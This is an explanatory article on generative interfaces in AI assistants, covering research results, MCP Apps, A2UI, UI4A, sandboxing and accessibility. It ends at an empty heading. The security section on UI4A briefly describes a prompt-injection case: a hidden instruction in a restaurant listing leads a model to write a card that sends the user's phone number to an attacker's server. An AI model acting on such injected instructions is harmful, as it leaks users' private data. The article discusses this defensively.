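The plan has two levels, the first of which is a graph of the interface's views and the user actions that lead from one to another. Below that, a finite state machine describes how each part behaves. It has states, events, a starting state and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and event. For the button at Lucia's, the states might be "editing", "sending" and "booked". Pressing the button while editing would lead to sending, and pressing it again while sending would change nothing. Including the rule for the repeated press should make the model less likely to produce a button that books the table twice.

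The model can use ready-made clocks, maps, calculators and charts when it writes the code. It produces several candidate pages, and a model scores them out of 100 on criteria it has written for that question. The system then rewrites the best candidate until a version scores 90 or five rounds have passed.

For the main test, Claude 3.7 generated 100 questions, and three people compared the answers to each. The generated interface won 84% of comparisons with Claude 3.7's text replies and lost 12%. The paper's summary reports the difference as a "72%" improvement. Against GPT-4o's text, the interface won 69% and lost 30%. It won 75% and lost 17% against pages that Claude 3.7 wrote when the prompt only asked for a UI, so the system's extra steps improve the result.

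The structured plan seems to have contributed little of that improvement. A version with a plan in ordinary prose and no revision beat the full system in 13% of comparisons. Using the structured plan instead raised this to 17%, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions. Adding rounds of revision raised it to 31%. Revision is also the slow part, and the paper reports delays of up to several minutes.

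The interface's margin over chat shrank when real users supplied the questions. Seventy-six participants each contributed five requests they would typically make to a chatbot, and the interface won 50.8% of those comparisons and lost 41.1%. This is probably the best available estimate of the margin for a general assistant. Results in the main test also varied widely by subject, with raters preferring the interface for 94% of data-analysis questions but only 50% of those on advanced AI. The system builds an interface for every question, including those that don't need one, and Chen and colleagues suggest adding a step that first decides whether to build one.

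### Whether users finish the task

People may prefer an interface that doesn't help them complete a task. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) measured completed tasks rather than preferences, using a system called GenUI-Harness. One agent looks up the relevant records in a database. A second writes a React form that shows the options found and asks only for the information still missing. The first agent then uses the submitted answers to make the booking or other change. The forms use Material UI, a library of ready-made React components, so the model writes code but doesn't have to create every button from scratch.

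The main test had 300 tasks in areas such as flights, hotels and shopping. A model played the user, and the requests deliberately left out details. A task counted as complete only if the database ended up in exactly the right state. The researchers ran each task three times and measured the share of tasks completed at least once. Averaged over nine models, that share was 4.48 percentage points higher with generated forms than with smolagents, an agent framework that communicates in text.

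Much of the average gain comes from gpt-oss-120b, whose share rose by almost 18 points. Without that model, the average gain is about 2.8 points. A different text-based framework did better with gpt-oss-120b than the forms did. For Claude Opus 5, the forms raised the share from 44.67% to 46.67%.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the form itself matters. The researchers trained a small model to write the forms and used it in place of five larger models for that step, leaving the earlier database search unchanged. Average success rose for all five, by 2.4 to 8.8 points. Bad forms also explain many of the failures. In 52% of failed cases the simulated user couldn't operate the form, and in 44.5% the final action had the wrong values. One form allowed a single choice where the user needed several, and another fixed the cabin class at the wrong value. Both were working code, and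 an agent could make the same mistakes with approved components.

Human reviewers also compared the two ways of communicating, and forms cut the exchange from 3.4 rounds to 1.2. The researchers had selected 100 tasks in which the form worked every time, so this result measures the saving when forms work, not the average saving. All the systems compared with GenUI-Harness used text, so these results don't show that code is better than a catalog. A later section covers an experiment that gave the same tasks to both formats.

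### How good the pages are

Sawicki, Leś and colleagues (2026) ran an early test of quality in *Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Designed GUI*. They had three models each produce three versions of a support chat, a technicians' panel and a manager's dashboard, then asked three experts to evaluate the 27 mock-ups. The dashboards had sensible layouts but often lacked menus or had chart controls that did nothing. Scores for the same dashboard prompt were fairly steady, at 71% to 75% of the maximum for DeepSeek R1 and 64% to 78% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Scores for the chat screens varied more, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three attempts receiving 74%, 62% and 39%.

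Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of current quality. Newer models still vary in reliability. In *UI2App* (2026), six of them generated 45 web applications three times each, and 166 of the 810 results didn't run. About 98.5% of the applications ran for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Kimi K2.5 averaged 76% and differed noticeably between rounds. This doesn't contradict Google's figure of zero, because more can go wrong in a whole application than in a single page.

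Getting a generated page to run is also easier than designing it well. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 interfaces from five tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, together with the tools' explanations of their design choices. About a quarter of what the explanations described was missing from the interface. The researchers also checked for basic principles that each task implied without stating, such as showing the user what is happening and preventing errors. The tools did well on structure and appearance, but on interactive tasks, which started with a simple reservation form, four of the five met at most one of 16 principles, and ChatGPT met six. A booking page with these gaps might look finished but leave the user unsure whether the table is booked.

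Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AUV-Bench*, had an AI judge score the looks of pages from seven leading models on a five-point scale, adjusted to match professional designers' ratings. The averages ran from 2.78 to 3.18, and most models stayed close to 3 after revising their work in Claude Code, a coding agent. Kimi-K3 had the highest average, 3.18, and won nearly 80% of its comparisons with other models' pages. A page design can thus be mediocre and still have a high win rate, so Google's 82.8% win rate against chat replies does not by itself show that its pages are well designed.

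### The same request twice

Studies disagree about how much colour varies when a request is repeated, but they fairly consistently find that layout changes little. Zhang and colleagues report that repeated requests often produce nearly the same colours, fonts and styling, which is unhelpful for designers looking for ideas. When they added a step that proposes three themes and picks one at random, screenshots differed more, but the underlying HTML structure stayed similar. *Vibe to Code* (2026) tested a different tool on a very small sample, rerunning three prompts three times each, and found that the layout generally held but colours and fonts usually changed. Imteyaz and colleagues, who compared tools with one another, also found more variation in colour than in layout.

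A consistent look across pages is mostly an advantage for a host application. Google's researchers could make the pages look more alike by replacing the short style section of their instructions with a detailed one, which the pages followed down to the generated images and icons. This gives a business some control over its branding, but the model can still depart from the instructions, whereas an A2UI agent cannot set the colour of a native button.

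A stable general layout may not be enough for someone in the middle of a task. *Maru* (2026) gives the example of a user who gets a table of New York apartments and comes to rely on its rows and columns to compare them. Nothing guarantees that the next generated interface will still have the table. Google instructs the model to modify the existing page, but the model writes out the whole page again for each follow-up and could lose something each time.

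### Pages that some users cannot use

Accessibility is the clearest weakness. For *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had current coding agents build 90 websites from three project descriptions, and ran automated checks while a script used each site. Eighty of the 90 passed every functional test. None was fully accessible, and all 90 had text with too little contrast against its background. In 27 of the 30 meal planners, which are full of forms, input fields lacked reliable labels. A blind user with a screen reader may hear that a field exists but not that it is for the party size. Three blind testers found between two and ten problems on each site whose results the paper lists.

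These agents had far more opportunity to check their work than a model writing one page for a chat. They took about 79 actions per site on average, nearly half of them for verification, but none checked accessibility specifically. Accessibility scores also varied when the same set-up was run three times, with an average gap of 6.6 points out of 100 between the best and worst runs.

On 24 of the set-ups, giving the agents a file of general accessibility instructions raised the mean accessibility score from 88.1 to 92.1 but lowered the functional score by 19 points. Still, no site passed every check. With a catalog, the host's developers can correct the contrast of a text style once for every interface that uses it. The agent would still have to supply labels, however, and Huq and colleagues didn't test any catalogs.

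Generated code can also repair pages that people made badly. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) draws on six studies of online marketplaces with blind, low-vision and older users. Sellers upload blurred photographs and leave out sizes, and the page structure changes from one listing to the next. One of the paper's remedies rewrites a listing's HTML for the user's screen reader at the moment of use. Generating the page on demand suits this case because a fixed design can't anticipate every seller's omissions.

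### Products that work this way

Google began putting the system into the Gemini app and Google Search when it announced *Generative UI* on 18 November 2025. The Gemini app has two related features, dynamic view and visual layout. According to Google's *Use visual layout or dynamic view in Gemini Apps*, dynamic view designs and codes an interface for the specific prompt, and visual layout produces a magazine-style page with photographs and interactive modules. Both are experimental, and as of April 2026 dynamic view was not available in the mobile app. 9to5Google (2025) reported that at launch each user's Tools menu had only one of the two, and that AI Mode in Google Search added interactive tools and simulations to its answers alongside tables and images.

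Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* (2026) introduced something smaller than a web page: visuals that appear within a reply and that Claude can change as the conversation goes on. Noqta's *Claude Can Now Create Interactive Charts and Diagrams Directly in Chat* reports that Claude builds them from HTML and SVG, a format that describes drawings as shapes. They differ from Claude's older artifacts, which are documents and tools for the user to keep or share. In September 2026 the visuals were still in beta, open to all users on web and desktop.

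Claude also decides whether to draw anything, a step missing from Chen and colleagues' system. According to Anthropic's *Custom visuals in chat and Cowork*, Claude draws a visual when it would explain something better than text, and users can ask for one directly. In an example from Anthropic's *Custom visuals*, a fundraiser types a campaign goal and Claude draws a pyramid of the gifts needed to reach it. The pyramid changes shape as the fundraiser drags the goal up or down. A diagram like this needs much less code than a full page, so the user should wait less.

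## Alation's data feed inside Claude, and the use of sandboxed web pages

Claude can also display interfaces from other companies, such as Alation, whose software helps businesses keep track of their data. Alation builds feeds of metric cards and charts with A2UI, which limits agents to components the application has approved. In an example from Motwani, a user asks Claude for a feed about profitable products, and the feed appears in the conversation with Alation's custom components. Each chart can show the database query and the data behind it. A user who opens the same feed in Alation's application sees a "nearly identical layout".

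Alation can install any renderer and components in its own application, but not in Claude, which belongs to Anthropic. To show a feed in Claude, Alation has to send something Claude can already display, such as a web page in a sandboxed iframe. The page can include its own A2UI renderer.

### How the feed reaches Claude

The companies describe the route across several documents. Alation's set-up guide, *Claude*, explains how a customer adds Alation to Claude as a custom connector by entering the address of a remote MCP server and access credentials. Alation runs a separate server for each customer, according to its *MCP Quick Start*. Alation's *Using the MCP Server* lists the tools that Claude can then call, including catalog search, database queries and chart generation, but doesn't mention feeds or A2UI.

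Anthropic's *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* explains that any MCP server can deliver an interactive interface to Claude as an MCP App. Motwani adds that A2UI's web renderers work inside MCP Apps, which lets A2UI screens appear in Claude. The feed is therefore almost certainly an MCP App from Alation's server with an A2UI renderer inside the page.

The feed is "the same" only within some limits. Every request carries the user's identity, so two colleagues with different permissions can get different results from the same tool. Some of Alation's tools need approval, which the user can give only in Alation's own web application. A tool call stops after 30 seconds, or up to 60 if the customer raises the limit. Alation also has an app in ChatGPT, which OpenAI lists as offering widgets built from "Alation primitives".

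### From a tool call to a page on the screen

Before MCP Apps, each host displayed a service's interface in its own way, and developers had to write an adapter for each host. Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef had created MCP-UI, a project for sending interfaces over MCP, and OpenAI had built a separate toolkit for ChatGPT. *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), written with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, combined the two approaches in one specification, which became MCP's first official extension in January 2026.

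When Claude connects to a server, it reports that it can display MCP Apps, and the server lists its tools. A tool with an interface has an extra entry pointing to a page. With invented names, the entry for a feed might look like this:

```json
{ "name": "show_feed",
  "description": "Show a feed of metrics on a topic",
  "inputSchema": { "type": "object",
    "properties": { "topic": { "type": "string" } } },
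  "_meta": { "ui": { "resourceUri": "ui://example-data/feed" } } }
```

The `ui://` address identifies a page stored on the MCP server and doesn't work in a browser. The host requests the page through its MCP connection, and the server returns an HTML document, normally with its JavaScript included. The host can fetch and store the page before anyone asks for a feed.

When the user asks about profitable products, the model calls `show_feed` with that topic. The host forwards the call to the server and opens the page. A host that runs in a browser needs two nested iframes. The outer iframe must have a different origin from the host's so that scripts can run in it without reaching the conversation. The outer iframe then loads the service's HTML into the inner one under a content security policy. A desktop application can display the page in a single iframe.

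The page and the host communicate only through messages. First the page reports that it has started, and the host replies with details such as the light or dark theme, the user's language and the available space. The host then sends the tool's arguments, followed by the result once the server returns it.

That result gives the model a text version and can also give the page a fuller set of data, which stays out of the model's context. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* explains that this lets a server supply plenty of data for a chart without filling up the model's context. The drawback is that the user may see figures the model never received. If the user asks why profits fell in March, Claude may have only a short summary to work from, unless it calls another tool or the page has passed the figures along.

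Once the feed is open, the page can send the host several kinds of request:

| Request | What the host does |
|---|---|
| `tools/call` | Forwards the call to the service's server and returns the result to the page |
| `ui/update-model-context` | Saves information for the model's next turn, replacing the page's previous update |
| `ui/message` | Adds a message to the conversation, which prompts the model to respond |
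| `ui/open-link` | Opens a web address in the user's browser |

The host can refuse these requests, and it can ask the user before it forwards a tool call or posts a message.

Accounts differ on how much of this goes through the model. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026) quotes Salomon and Yosef's keynote, in which they said that a click goes to the host, "which routes it back through the model". But their specification allows a `tools/call` request to go from the page to the host, on to the server and back without involving the model. A server can also reserve a tool for the page, and the host must then leave that tool off the model's list. A button that reveals the query behind a chart could work this way, so the user wouldn't have to wait for the model. The host handles every such request, but information about it reaches the model only if the page or the host passes it on.

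Before closing the page, the host notifies it so it can save its state. Anthropic tells developers to store anything worth keeping on their own servers, because a page reloaded in Claude starts from its original HTML. As of April 2026, each new tool call also replaced the page on screen with a fresh one, which is disruptive in a crowded dashboard. The specification's working group was exploring a proposal, App Tools, that would let an agent operate the page already open.

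### What the host can inspect

The page for a feed is a template that can display profitable products today and late deliveries tomorrow, because the data arrives separately. Developers usually write the template long before the user's request, so the host has time to examine it. Google Research's system creates its page only after the user asks a question, so anyone reviewing the code would have to do it while the user waits.

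Salomon and colleagues chose this deliberately. Under MCP-UI, a tool could return a page as part of its result, which is more convenient for the service's developers. The specification's first version left out that option, partly because it makes review harder, and left out pages hosted at ordinary web addresses for similar reasons.

A host can search the HTML for obviously malicious patterns. It can also calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the page changes, and use it to approve or block the page. The specification only suggests these checks, though it requires the sandbox and the blocking of connections to undeclared servers. Model Context Protocol also tells users to vet servers carefully before connecting them.

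Each page comes with a declaration of the outside servers it needs:

```json
{ "_meta": { "ui": { "csp": {
  "connectDomains": ["https://data.example.com"],
  "resourceDomains": ["https://cdn.example.com"] } } } }
```

The first list covers servers the page can exchange data with. The second covers sources of images, fonts, styles and scripts. If the developers declare nothing, the host has to block all outside connections. The host can also block connections the developers declared, but it can't allow any they didn't.

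External scripts weaken the review because their owner can change them after the host has approved the HTML. Anthropic advises developers to list only sources they would trust to supply executable code. Even a page that declares no outside sources can change its behaviour after approval, because the standard policy permits inline scripts. The page could insert text from a tool result as a script and run it, and the hash of the original HTML would stay the same.

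The host can log every message that the page sends it, but the log doesn't show what the page is displaying or what the user has typed unless the page includes this in a message. The log also misses requests to servers on the `connectDomains` list, because the page sends those directly. For a fuller record, the host could refuse those connections and make the page send its requests as tool calls. In either case, the code that calculates a profit figure runs on the service's server, where the host cannot inspect it.

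When a page includes an A2UI renderer, the HTML contains the code for the components, and the layout arrives later as data. A reviewer reading the HTML could therefore work out which kinds of chart the page can draw, but not which charts a particular user will see. If the layout arrives in a tool result, the host can at least log it, and a list of components is easier to read than a program.

An MCP App doesn't have to be written by a human developer. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a tool can point to HTML that the server generates on the fly, and Claude's generated visuals already run on MCP Apps. The sandbox works the same way in those cases, but reviewing the code in advance helps only if it doesn't change afterwards.

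### Combining A2UI with MCP Apps

Google has published demonstrations of three combinations. They place the service's code in different locations, and so depend on different protections:

| Design | Interface code on the user's device | Where it runs | What protects the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2UI from an MCP server | The host's | Host application | The host's catalog and validation |
| MCP App inside an A2UI surface | The host's and the app's | Host application, with the app in an iframe | The host's catalog for the native parts, its sandbox for the app |
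| A2UI renderer inside an MCP App | The service's | Iframe | The host's sandbox and content security policy |

In the demonstration of A2UI from an MCP server, the user picks a cooking style and a type of protein in a form and gets a recipe card. The form is a fixed A2UI message stored on the server. The recipe card is a new message that a tool returns after the user presses the form's button. Both messages have the MIME type `application/a2ui+json`, which lets the host send them to its own renderer. The server sends no code, so the host doesn't need an iframe.

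This is the simplest way for a service to use the host's native controls, provided the host has an A2UI renderer. Google was considering an MCP extension to make such support easier. The design also gives the service less information. MCP tools often run ordinary code without a model, and if a service adds one, that model receives the tool's arguments and its standing instructions but not the whole conversation.

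Google used the video game Pong as an example of an MCP App inside an A2UI surface. The agent sends two score cards, which the host draws itself, and a third component containing the game's entire code. The ball and paddles move inside an iframe, where network delay doesn't affect them. When someone scores, the game sends an event through the host to the agent, which updates the score cards.

The game's code reaches the host by a different route from that of an ordinary MCP App. The MCP server sends it to the agent, which places it in the A2UI message, so the host receives it only when it is about to display the game. Unless the host already has an approved copy for comparison, it cannot review the page in advance and must trust the agent not to have altered the code.

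A host can avoid that risk by limiting what the component does. In Wang and Tian's restaurant finder, a custom `GoogleMap` component shows Google Maps in an iframe. The agent places pins and adjusts the map's position but doesn't supply the map's code.

Google's third demonstration, a text editor, has the same design that Alation appears to use. The user highlights a passage, and a model on the service's server chooses controls for revising it. The server sends the controls as A2UI, and the editor's page draws them with its own renderer. The user adjusts them and presses "Generate Revision". The host application doesn't need to support A2UI because it only displays a web page.

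The host treats the whole page as foreign code and doesn't validate those A2UI messages against a catalog of its own. The catalog inside the page is still useful to the service because it restricts what the service's own model can put there, even if the highlighted text contains a hidden instruction.

Custom components are probably the best reason for Alation to use this design. If Alation's server sent plain A2UI to Claude, Claude would need a renderer and an implementation of Alation's custom cards in its catalog. Anthropic would have little reason to build and maintain those cards for one company. With an MCP App, Alation can package the cards with the page. Atlassian doesn't have this problem when its agents ask questions on cards in Jira, because it owns Jira and can add whatever components its agents need.

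### Matching Claude or matching Alation

An interface can match the host or the service's brand, and these goals can conflict. An analyst who uses Alation every day will recognise its charts in Claude and know where to find the query behind a figure. Someone who has connected Claude to ten services may prefer all of them to work like Claude.

Salomon and Yosef emphasise the service's brand. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's account of their keynote, when a tool returns only text, the product loses the design its customers recognise and becomes "a boring, flat database". MCP Apps let a service bring that design into the conversation.

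Motwani promises that A2UI will be "native to your brand", but which brand users see depends on who built the components. Gemini Enterprise draws A2UI messages in its own design language, so a restaurant's agent looks like Gemini Enterprise. The feed in Claude uses Alation's components, so it looks like Alation unless Alation's developers decide otherwise. "Nearly identical layout" means that the feed in Claude looks much like Alation. The feed may still look different from the rest of the conversation, and Motwani gives no measurements of either similarity.

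Claude helps developers match its appearance by sending the page named values for colours, fonts, text sizes, borders, corners and shadows. The specification leaves out spacing because changing it can break a layout. It also has no shared component library, because the designers concluded that no single library would suit every host. A page can therefore take on Claude's colours while keeping its own buttons and charts. Hosts don't have to send every value, so a page may mix some of the host's colours with its own defaults, and these can clash.

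Developers write the page's styles themselves, but Anthropic's design guidelines call for Claude's colours on backgrounds, text, borders and icons, with brand colours kept for accents. A card within the conversation should have at most two actions and four or five data points. Developers should also avoid drop-down menus, because the edge of the iframe can cut them off. A feed with several charts would exceed those limits, so it would fit better in the side panel or full screen, which Anthropic recommends for larger displays.

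Anthropic's *Blend your MCP App with Claude's theme* explains how to make an app look like part of the conversation "rather than an embedded box". A borderless page with Claude's fonts and background looks tidier, but it gives the user fewer clues that another company wrote it. Salomon and colleagues advise hosts to mark the boundaries of sandboxed content clearly, since a page can display misleading information.

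The same MCP App won't look exactly the same in every host. By default, Claude shows pages without a border on the web but with one on phones, and other hosts have different defaults. The specification allows a floating window, while Claude offers only inline and full-screen modes. A page that embeds another website also needs separate permission from Claude. Developers can write one page for all these hosts but still need to check it in each.

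### Controls and accessibility on phones

Motwani's claim of "complete native fidelity" both in a company's own application and in assistants that host MCP Apps is too generous for the assistants. On phones, Claude displays MCP Apps in a WebView, a browser window built into another application. Alation's page would therefore use web controls in Claude's iPhone app, even though A2UI has a separate renderer that can draw native iPhone controls. Some web fields open the phone's own date picker, however, so the user may not notice the difference on a simple form.

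When a page appears inside the conversation on a phone, a vertical swipe scrolls the conversation instead of the page, and Claude cuts off content that is too tall. Horizontal swipes still work for maps and carousels. The page can't access the camera, microphone or location on Android, but it can request the camera or microphone on an iPhone.

Anthropic leaves accessibility to the app's developers, who have to provide sufficient contrast, keyboard controls and text alternatives for images, and test the page with assistive technology. A finished template at least gives them time to do so. If Alation uses the same chart component in Claude and in its own application, one correction can improve both. The server or the agent will still have to supply a description of each chart's particular figures.

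### The same description on different platforms

When A2UI 1.0 was released, renderers existed for three web frameworks, Flutter (a framework for building apps that run on several platforms), and native iPhone and Android apps. Android Developers' *Agent-to-UI renderer for Jetpack Compose (A2UI)* describes how the Android renderer turns A2UI messages into elements of Jetpack Compose, Android's interface toolkit.

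In *Rendering AI agent generated UI using Jetpack Compose A2UI and Koog*, O'Reilly (2026) tried the Android renderer in a sample application that displays climate data on several platforms. All versions shared the agent's code, but the A2UI libraries he used worked only on Android, so the other versions continued to answer in text. His renderer was labelled 1.0.0-alpha01 but his example messages used A2UI 0.9, so developers can't assume the two version numbers match.

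O'Reilly also added his own components to the basic catalog, and the renderer generated a description of the combined catalog for the model. As with the floor plan at Lucia's, another platform would need its own code to draw those components.

Gemini Enterprise shows the version problem on a larger scale. In May 2026, it still displayed an older form of A2UI in which each component contains its own data. Newer hosts could accept the components and data separately. Wang and Tian's restaurant agent supported both forms and chose between them by reading a header in each request. Users of either kind of host could get a working date picker, but the agent's developers had to maintain two sets of messages.

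Gemini Enterprise draws the interface itself, which saves the restaurant's developers that work but limits them to the version and components it supports.

An MCP App avoids much of this dependence because the renderer comes with the page. Alation can choose one version of A2UI, include its custom components and update them together without waiting for Anthropic. By April 2026, hosts that supported MCP Apps included Claude, ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. In a host without that support, a tool should still return text, so someone who asked for profitable products would get the figures but not the interactive charts.

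## UI4A and ChatGPT's Intelligent UI, two designs built on component libraries

In UI4A, a model writes a small program for each request, using ready-made components so that it doesn't have to write elements such as buttons from scratch. By contrast, when a service puts an A2UI renderer inside an MCP App, the layout is data, and developers write the code for the surrounding page beforehand. Mind Lab, the research group behind a personal assistant called Macaron, described UI4A in August 2026 in *Macaron-V1*. Two months later, OpenAI gave ChatGPT its own component library.

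### Why Mind Lab moved away from A2UI

Mind Lab had trained models to write A2UI before it criticised the format. It released A2UI adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights, for three large models of different sizes. *Macaron A2UI Venti*, the page that accompanies one of the adapters, says the adapter takes the conversation, the state of the product and the available actions, and returns a short text reply with one A2UI card. The card may be valid JSON but still a weak answer. The adapter may also invent actions if developers don't clearly specify the available ones, so Mind Lab tells developers to validate every card and to ask the user before doing anything irreversible.

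Mind Lab then built A2UI into a full assistant, described in *Macaron-V1-Preview* (2026), and extended the protocol where it was "not flexible or general enough". By August, Mind Lab had replaced the assistant's A2UI adapter with one for UI4A. *Macaron-V1* explains the switch: "The schema's ceiling caps the model's ceiling." For example, a model may be able to draw the floor plan at Lucia's even though the catalog has no floor-plan component.

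Mind Lab used version 0.8 of A2UI. Later versions may have fixed some of the problems it had, though not the catalog limit. Mind Lab's scores don't show that the switch produced better cards, because the underlying model, the format and the benchmark all changed at the same time.

Mind Lab also argues more generally that the software around a model should get lighter as the model gets stronger. This is persuasive for one of a schema's two functions, helping a weak model produce something that works, because better models need less of that help. But a schema also limits what a hostile message can do to the host, and that limit is no less useful when the model is stronger.

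### A floor plan written as code

*Macaron-V1* sums up UI4A as "import + component + state + Action". The model can import from Mind Lab's own curated registry or from common public libraries, such as Recharts for charts and KaTeX for mathematical notation. It can also write raw HTML and CSS when no component fits. State is the data the interface has to keep, such as the current party size.

The following sketch has invented names and shows how a model might build the floor plan that A2UI's basic catalog couldn't:

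```tsx
import { useState } from "react";
import { Card, NumberField, PhoneField, ActionButton } from "registry";

export default function Booking({ tables }) {
  const [size, setSize] = useState(2);
  const [chosen, setChosen] = useState(null);
  const [phone, setPhone] = useState("");
  const colour = t =>
    t.id === chosen ? "green" : t.seats < size ? "grey" : "white";

  return (
    <Card title="Choose a table at Lucia's">
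      <NumberField label="Party size" value={size} onChange={setSize} />
      <svg viewBox="0 0 300 200">
        {tables.map(t => (
          <circle key={t.id} cx={t.x} cy={t.y} r="12" stroke="black"
            fill={colour(t)} onClick={() => setChosen(t.id)} />
        ))}
      </svg>
      <PhoneField label="Phone" value={phone} onChange={setPhone} />
      <ActionButton action="request_table"
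        data={{ size, table: chosen, phone }}>
        Request this table
      </ActionButton>
    </Card>
  );
}
```

The card, the two fields and the button come from the registry, but the model draws the floor plan itself, showing each table as a circle. Tables that are too small turn grey as the user changes the party size. The host's developers didn't have to foresee the need for a floor plan, and the user's device redraws it without contacting the agent's server.

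The sketch also has a kind of bug that both models and people write. The code compiles and the components are all fine, but a user can still tap a grey table, which then turns green. Keyboard users can't select a table at all, because a plain circle doesn't respond to the keyboard. If the host's developers had built a `FloorPlan` component, they could have fixed both problems once for every restaurant.

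The same program can work with the web frameworks React, Vue, Svelte and SolidJS. Mind Lab also plans renderers for Flutter and native phone apps, and expects each new target to need only a small renderer and a set of matching components. That seems right for the imported parts, since a phone could draw its own number field. It is less clear how a native renderer would handle code that relies on browser features.

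### Four facts about every button press

UI4A describes every user gesture as an object with four fields. For the button in the sketch, they might contain the following:

| Field | What it records | For "Request this table" |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The surface the gesture came from | The booking card |
| State | The data the action read | Party size, table, phone number |
| Execution | A local function or an event for the agent | An event for the agent |
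| Visibility | Who may see the data | The model may see the party size and table, but not the phone number |

The runtime, the software that runs the card, uses this to decide whether to handle the gesture locally, ask the user first or send an event to the agent. Choosing a table would be handled locally. Requesting it commits the user to something, so the runtime could ask the user first.

*Macaron-V1* calls the restriction on what the model receives a "NoAI boundary". The phone number could go straight to the restaurant's booking system, and the model would receive only confirmation that the request succeeded. UI4A thus gives developers a standard place to declare that a value must not reach the model, whereas Genkit passes a button's values to the model by default.

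### Which protections survive arbitrary code

An A2UI host runs no code from the agent unless the host's own catalog allows it, whereas a UI4A host runs the agent's code as soon as it renders a card. *Macaron-V1* describes UI4A's boundaries as "runtime-enforced", but its description of the design doesn't explain how. The boundaries would have to include something like the sandbox and content security policy that protect the user from any other generated page.

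The action object also depends on the sandbox's restrictions. In the sketch, the phone number leaves the card through `ActionButton`, where the runtime can inspect it. A model following a hidden instruction in a restaurant listing could write a card that sends the number directly to an attacker's server without creating an action, so the runtime would never receive the four fields. If the sandbox blocks every connection except the one to the runtime, the card can send data only through an action, which the runtime can refuse.

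Even then, some fields are easier to trust than others. The runtime can identify which card sent a message, so it can determine the origin itself. It also controls whether an event goes to the agent. State and visibility are harder, because code can copy data. A card might build the sentence "Table for two, call 555 0142" and send it as a note for the agent. Unless the runtime tracks where each piece came from, the note won't carry the phone number's label. A model could write such a card by accident when generating a confirmation.

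A2UI hosts face a milder version of this problem. Before the user presses a button, the renderer can read which paths the button's values come from and which functions combine them. With a general program, the host may have to run the code to work out in advance what a button will send.

The benefits that remain are mostly in quality rather than security. An imported date field still has the label, contrast and keyboard support that its developers gave it. A compiler can catch a missing component before the user sees the card. Neither protection covers the parts the model wrote itself.

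Mind Lab provides no separate safety evaluation or red-team test, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It says its results shouldn't count as evidence that the release is suitable for safety-critical use. The protections in UI4A are reasonably designed, but there is no published test of how well they work.

### Half the tokens of HTML

UI4A cards were shorter than the matching raw HTML pages in all 48 examples from an internal gallery. They averaged about 672 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), compared with about 1,224 for HTML, a reduction of 45%. This is expected, since an import replaces code that the model would otherwise write out.

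The comparison doesn't control for quality, however. A card can be shorter because it has fewer features, and nobody scored the pairs to check that they did the same job. Mind Lab acknowledges this limitation and adds that the counts don't establish a difference in delay or serving cost. The comparison also leaves out A2UI, the format that Mind Lab had just abandoned.

How much the saving matters depends on the model's speed. In *Macaron-V1-Preview*, Mind Lab argued that users stop waiting for an interface after five seconds, and reported generating A2UI at 3 milliseconds per token. At that rate, the 672-token card takes about 2 seconds and the 1,224-token card 3.7, both under the limit. One set-up for *Macaron-V1*, designed for very long inputs, averaged 8.6 milliseconds per token. At that speed the cards would take 5.8 and 10.5 seconds, not counting any initial delay.

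*Macaron-V1* also reports that the first part of an interactive card can appear up to about six times sooner. That figure measures the combined effect of UI4A, streaming, partial drawing and an adapter that skips reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working out its answer. Skipping those tokens could account for much of the gain, and would also speed up A2UI or HTML.

### Cards that work and cards worth showing

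Mind Lab's benchmark, UI4A-Bench, asks models for 161 cards. Software compiles each card and opens it in a browser, and an evaluation agent clicks, types and scrolls at the size of a phone screen. The final score combines five measures:

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Visual quality | 38% |
| Interaction | 20% |
| Task quality | 18% |
| Meeting the request's constraints | 16% |
| Compiling and rendering | 8% |

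Macaron-V1-Venti, Mind Lab's largest model, scored 87.8 out of 100. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.9, GPT-5.5 scored 72.1, and GLM-5.2, the model Macaron is built on, scored 67.1. Mind Lab rescales the weighted total to get these scores, so a 12-point lead doesn't mean that 12 more cards in every 100 worked. All the models wrote UI4A code, so the benchmark can't show whether UI4A is better than A2UI or HTML.

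The scores partly support Mind Lab's claim that models can already write this kind of code. Without a UI4A adapter, Opus 4.8 scored 93.4 on interaction, against 95.0 for Macaron. Macaron led by more on following explicit requirements, where it beat Opus by 12 points, and on visual quality, where it beat GPT-5.5 by 6.6. The claim fits smaller models less well. Qwen3.6, with 35 billion parameters, scored only 33.9, while Mind Lab's version with four adapters scored 59.3.

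In one benchmark case, a user attaches an edited photograph and asks to see several looks before choosing one. Macaron's card shows the photograph, records the choice and offers a button to confirm it. GLM-5.2's card only describes the looks, without showing the photograph, and ends with a disabled prompt. Mind Lab presents this as a single illustration, but it shows why a card that compiles may still be useless.

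The interaction test can miss bugs as well. It records whether a control responds, whether the action changes something and whether the user sees feedback. The grey table in the sketch passes because it responds to a tap, changes the selection and turns green. The model that judges the rest of the card might flag that a party of six has just chosen a table for two, but the interaction criteria don't require it to.

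Mind Lab's main lesson from its A2UI work was that teaching a model when to show an interface matters more than teaching it how. UI4A-Bench doesn't test whether a model knows when to show one, because every prompt explicitly asks for an interface. In the deployed system, the general chat adapter first decides which of four specialist adapters should answer. This step took about half a second on average in Mind Lab's timing test. The interface specialist has further training in when to draw something. Each message goes to a single specialist, so someone who asks for advice, code and a chart in one message may need several turns to get all three.

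Other models can use UI4A without the adapter, but they need more tokens and time. Mind Lab's *Macaron V1 Venti* describes a plugin that lets the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code write UI4A interfaces and preview them in a browser.

### Intelligent UI in ChatGPT

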